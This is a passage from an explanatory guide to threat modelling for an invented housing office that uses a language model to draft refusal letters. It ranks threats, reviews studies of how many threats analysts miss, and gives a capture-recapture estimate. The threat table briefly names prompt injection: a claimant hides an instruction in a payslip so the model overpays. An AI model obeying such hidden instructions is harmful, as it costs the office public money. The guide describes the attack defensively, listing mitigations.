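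Beyer argues that without a statement of what the system must preserve, analysts tend to judge severity by how technical or recent a component looks. The invented office can use the four harms it named at the start to judge severity. For each threat, it can ask first whether anyone could undo the harm, then how many people it would affect, and finally how often it is likely to happen. The office can make easy repairs right away without ranking them, such as giving the login page a single error message.

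### Four threats and who can act on them

The office might use this rule to rank four of its threats as follows. The first frequency assumes that draft refusals are wrong as often as other drafts, which gives 30 refusals a day × 0.04 wrong × 0.5 missed × 5 days = 3 a week.

| Rank | Threat | How often | Worst result | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A caseworker approves a wrong refusal | About three times a week | A tenant loses their home | The deployer can re-check letters and hire staff. A legislator could set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. |
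| 2 | A violent former partner reads a tenant's new address in a shared account | Rarely | Someone is hurt or killed | The deployer can give the tenant a new account and hide the address from the old one. |
| 3 | A foreign court orders the vendor to keep prompts | Unknown | Every claimant's data stays abroad, where others may obtain it | The deployer can send less data, and the vendor can agree to store none. A regulator can order the office to stop sending it. Only legislators can settle the conflict between the two countries' laws. |
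| 4 | A claimant hides an instruction in a payslip | Unknown, but more often once word spreads that it works | The office pays too much and has to recover the money | The deployer can calculate awards with ordinary code. The vendor can make the model harder to fool. |

Multiplying likelihood by severity could easily rank the hidden instruction above the address. If the hidden instruction scored 3 on both, its total would be 9, against 5 for the address. A team of engineers might also prefer that order, because prompt injection is more familiar to them than domestic violence.

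"The deployer" is still too vague to be the owner of a task. The developers who reviewed AI-aware methods for Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues wanted clear ownership of threats before they would use such methods regularly. In the invented office, the manager could own the re-checks and the contract manager could own the retention terms, each with a date. Nobody there can change the law, but the office controls how much data it sends, and the contract manager can own that.

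W3C sorts responses into four kinds: eliminate the threat, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. Transferring or accepting a threat needs particular care in a public office. A contract can transfer the cost of a leak to the vendor, but the tenant's address will still be public. When the office accepts a threat, the tenants usually bear the harm. The record should therefore state who accepted the threat, why, and who would suffer if it happened.

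### How many threats analysts find

A ranking covers only the threats that somebody found. Scandariato and colleagues measured how many threats people are likely to find. Over three years, they had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a digital newspaper publishing system. The students worked in teams, mostly of four, with a catalogue of known threats to check against. Two experts decided which threats in the catalogue applied and marked the first two years' reports. One expert marked the third year's reports, which analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls.

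| Average result | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 10 | 4 |
| Elements in the diagram | 14 | 47 |
| Correct threats found per hour of one person's work | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were wrong | 19% | 24% |
| Share of applicable threats that teams missed | 64% | 69% |

Even at the faster rate, finding 50 correct threats would take one person about 28 hours. In the first two years, writing up the threats took about as long as finding them.

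Individual teams varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 of 55 applicable threats, while another found 8 of 60. The best team had the smallest diagram, with seven elements, but reported the most incorrect threats. Teams that spent more time didn't find more correct threats. The students thought STRIDE was fairly easy and didn't realise how much they had missed, so a team's confidence is poor evidence that its list is complete.

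These were students using the method for the first time, and experienced analysts may do better. But the students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who by Shostack's account had two hours at most. The test was also lenient, because a threat counted as missed only if it was in the catalogue, and one mention anywhere in the diagram was enough to count it as found.

*Empirical evaluation of a privacy-focused threat modeling methodology* (2014) reports three studies of how correct, complete and productive analysts are when they use LINDDUN, with results that were "encouraging, overall". But in her thesis a year later, Wuyts, who helped to develop the method, listed a low completeness rate among its shortcomings. To address this, she proposed that analysts use the element table as a checklist. Her criticism deserves some weight because developers have little reason to exaggerate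 their own method's faults.

Switching STRIDE variants probably won't help much. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared teams that worked element by element with teams that worked interaction by interaction, and found no significant difference in the share of correct threats or the number found per hour. Both groups reported fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than other kinds, partly because the table lists those categories for fewer elements. But Scandariato's students also got about as many repudiation threats wrong as right, so that category is worth a second look.

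### What helps a reviewer

About a fifth of reported threats may be wrong, so someone has to check the list. In an experiment by Mbaka and colleagues, reviewers did this using a sequence diagram, and their performance was statistically equivalent with and without a data flow diagram (Mbaka, 2025, *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*).

A related experiment added advice from a language model. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation*, planned four groups: one with a diagram, one with the model's advice, one with both and one with neither. Half of the threats participants assessed were real. In one of the fabricated threats, an outsider without an account changed the code in a GitHub project. According to Mbaka's summary, extra material did not improve the results, and neither did adding more of it. Participants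 found some plain text, such as the description of the threat, more useful.

The original design used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so current models might give better advice. The result for diagrams doesn't depend on the model, and it means that each entry should describe who does what, where, and with what result, so that a reviewer can judge it without reconstructing the whole system. But these reviewers only had to judge the threats on a list. They didn't have to find missing threats, which is the task Scandariato's students did worst on and one where a diagram is more likely to matter.

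### An estimate from two teams

Two teams that work separately can estimate how much both have missed. If the first finds *n*₁ threats, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* threats are on both lists, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose one team at the invented office finds 40 threats, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, so it seems to find about half of the threats that exist. Its 30 would then be half of the total, which makes *N* = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together, the teams have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different threats, so about 10 remain to be found.

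Biologists use this calculation to estimate fish populations. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish are in the next catch. Software engineers adopted it for inspections, in which several people read the same design separately and compare the faults they find. An early example is *Estimating software fault content before coding* (1992), by Eick, Loader and colleagues.

With lists this short, chance alone gives a plausible range of roughly 50 to 70 threats. A bigger problem is that threats, like fish, aren't equally easy to catch. Suppose there are really 100, of which 20 are obvious and 80 are obscure. Each team finds 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the obscure ones:

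- Each team finds 18 + 16 = 34 threats.
- On average, they have 16.2 + 3.2 = 19.4 in common.
- The estimate is 34 × 34 / 19.4, or about 60.

The teams would conclude that about 11 threats remain, when the true number is 51.

Sharing a diagram makes this worse. If both teams at the invented office work from a drawing that leaves out the manager, the court and the scanner, neither will find the threats that come from them. If there are 20 such threats in addition to the 60 on the drawing, the teams' lists stay the same. So does the estimate of 60, because the formula can't account for threats that neither team had a chance to find. The estimate implies that 10 threats remain, but the actual number is 30.

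Mistakes in the lists can instead make the estimate too high. Suppose a fifth of each team's threats are wrong and none of the wrong ones match. After a reviewer removes them, the lists have 32 and 24 entries, with the same 20 in common. The estimate falls from 60 to about 38, of which the teams have found 36. A stricter definition of a match also raises the estimate. With only 15 matches between the original lists, it would have been 80.

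The office should therefore check and merge the threats before calculating anything, and each team should make its own drawing from the running system and interviews. One team could include a tenants' adviser. But if the teams look for entirely different things, they will find few of the same threats for that reason alone, and the estimate will be too high. An estimate that many threats remain unfound is a good reason to keep looking, although the office would have only a weak reason to stop if the estimate were low.

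### Automated threat modelling

A language model can list threats in minutes, so it could serve as a cheap second team. Grofsky (2025) tested AegisShield, a tool that generates threats from a description of a system and live data about known attacks. He compared more than 8,000 of its threats with 243 that experts had written for 15 case studies. The tool's descriptions were easier to read than the experts' and similar in meaning. AegisShield linked 85.4% of its threats to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

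This shows that a model can write threats that resemble an expert's. It doesn't show how many of the 8,000 were true or which important threats were missing. Generated threats outnumbered expert ones by about 33 to 1, and somebody would have to check them. ATT&CK is a catalogue of what attackers do, so a good match with it is no evidence that the list covers threats such as a tired caseworker or a court order.

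Other tests have firmer benchmarks but narrower tasks. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), several models sorted six known threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE categories, and the researchers counted the wrong and missing labels. The models didn't have to discover the threats themselves. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) uses applications deliberately built with security flaws. This is a much better test of whether a tool misses things, because the researchers know in advance what an analysis should find. But the known flaws are in software, so a tool with a perfect score might still not notice that managers in the invented office count only finished letters.

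Beyer writes that when analysts use language models carelessly, the models produce generic lists, make plausible but unsupported assumptions about the system, and draw attack trees that look elegant but wouldn't work in practice. Beyer bases this on experience as a practitioner rather than an experiment, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. Beyer would still use language models to extract information and widen coverage, but would have senior reviewers judge severity and decide what the system must preserve.

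Better models won't solve the problem of missing information. A model given only the diagram has no information about the daily target or the vendor's pending sale. It may produce guesses about such things, but someone has to check whether they are true. The office could also give it interview notes, contracts and the record of exclusions, and require a supporting passage for every threat. A reviewer could then quickly delete threats that depend on a part the office doesn't have. Two runs of the same model on the same documents aren't two independent teams, so the office can't use their overlap for the estimate.

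### When to reopen the analysis

Every threat model depends on assumptions, and W3C advises groups to ask what threat would appear if each one failed. Van Landuyt and Joosen's study showed that analysts rarely write down this link between assumptions and threats. For the invented office, each entry needs to state the assumption, the threats it excludes, the event that could make it false, and the person who would notice.

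| Event | Assumption that may fail | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | About 4% of drafts are wrong | The test on old claims and the questions about caseworkers |
| The office gives the model a new tool, such as a search of tax records | The model can only write text | STRIDE and LINDDUN on the new flows, and the question of what the model may do |
| A law or ruling changes | Refusal letters explain enough | The office's duties, and the STPA questions about stopping letters |
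| The vendor has a new owner | The vendor deletes prompts after 30 days | The questions about who holds, sells and can demand the data |

Das Chowdhury and colleagues argue that threat modelling can't be done just once, because new features and outside services create new data flows and move trust boundaries. The makers of their messaging apps chose those changes, but three of the four events in the office's case could happen without a decision by anyone there. The contract can require the vendor to announce updates and sales, and somebody has to read the tribunal's rulings. A yearly review would catch some of the changes that everyone missed.

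A team may never write down assumptions that seem very safe, such as "Encryption protects payslips on their way to the vendor". The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December 2026, says that while testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

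The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They said the weaknesses don't affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and both brought forward their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and involved algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

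The invented office can't tell from this whether its assumption is false, and a likelihood score would be a guess, but it can still reopen the entry. Five flows on its original drawing run between the office and the claimant or the vendor. The IT administrators can ask which algorithms protect each one and when the suppliers will replace them. They should also consider that someone could record encrypted traffic now and read it years later. By then, a tenant's wage may no longer matter, but a diagnosis in an uploaded medical letter still might. Sending the vendor less data would help no matter which algorithms turn out to be weak.

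### Judging someone else's threat model

An outsider, such as a councillor or an auditor, can learn a lot about a finished threat model without repeating the analysis. W3C recommends publishing threat models for this kind of scrutiny and thinks attackers gain little from them. Its advice is for technical standards, so an office could reasonably withhold an unrepaired flaw until it has fixed it. These checks need only the document and an hour with the people who wrote it:

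- Follow one person's data through the diagram, from collection to deletion. If the staff have to explain a step that isn't there, the diagram is incomplete.
- Look for someone whom the system affects but who never uses it, and for a threat to that person.
- Pick the three highest-ranked threats and ask who is dealing with each one and by when.
- Find a threat that the organisation has accepted. Check who made that decision and who would suffer the harm.
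- Choose an assumption and ask what would show that it had failed. Then ask who would notice.
- Ask whether anyone looked for threats without first seeing the team's diagram, and what they found that the team hadn't.
- Bring a recent incident from another organisation, such as a court order to keep deleted chats, and ask where it would fit.
- Compare the date of the last revision with the dates of the latest model update, new tool and contract change.
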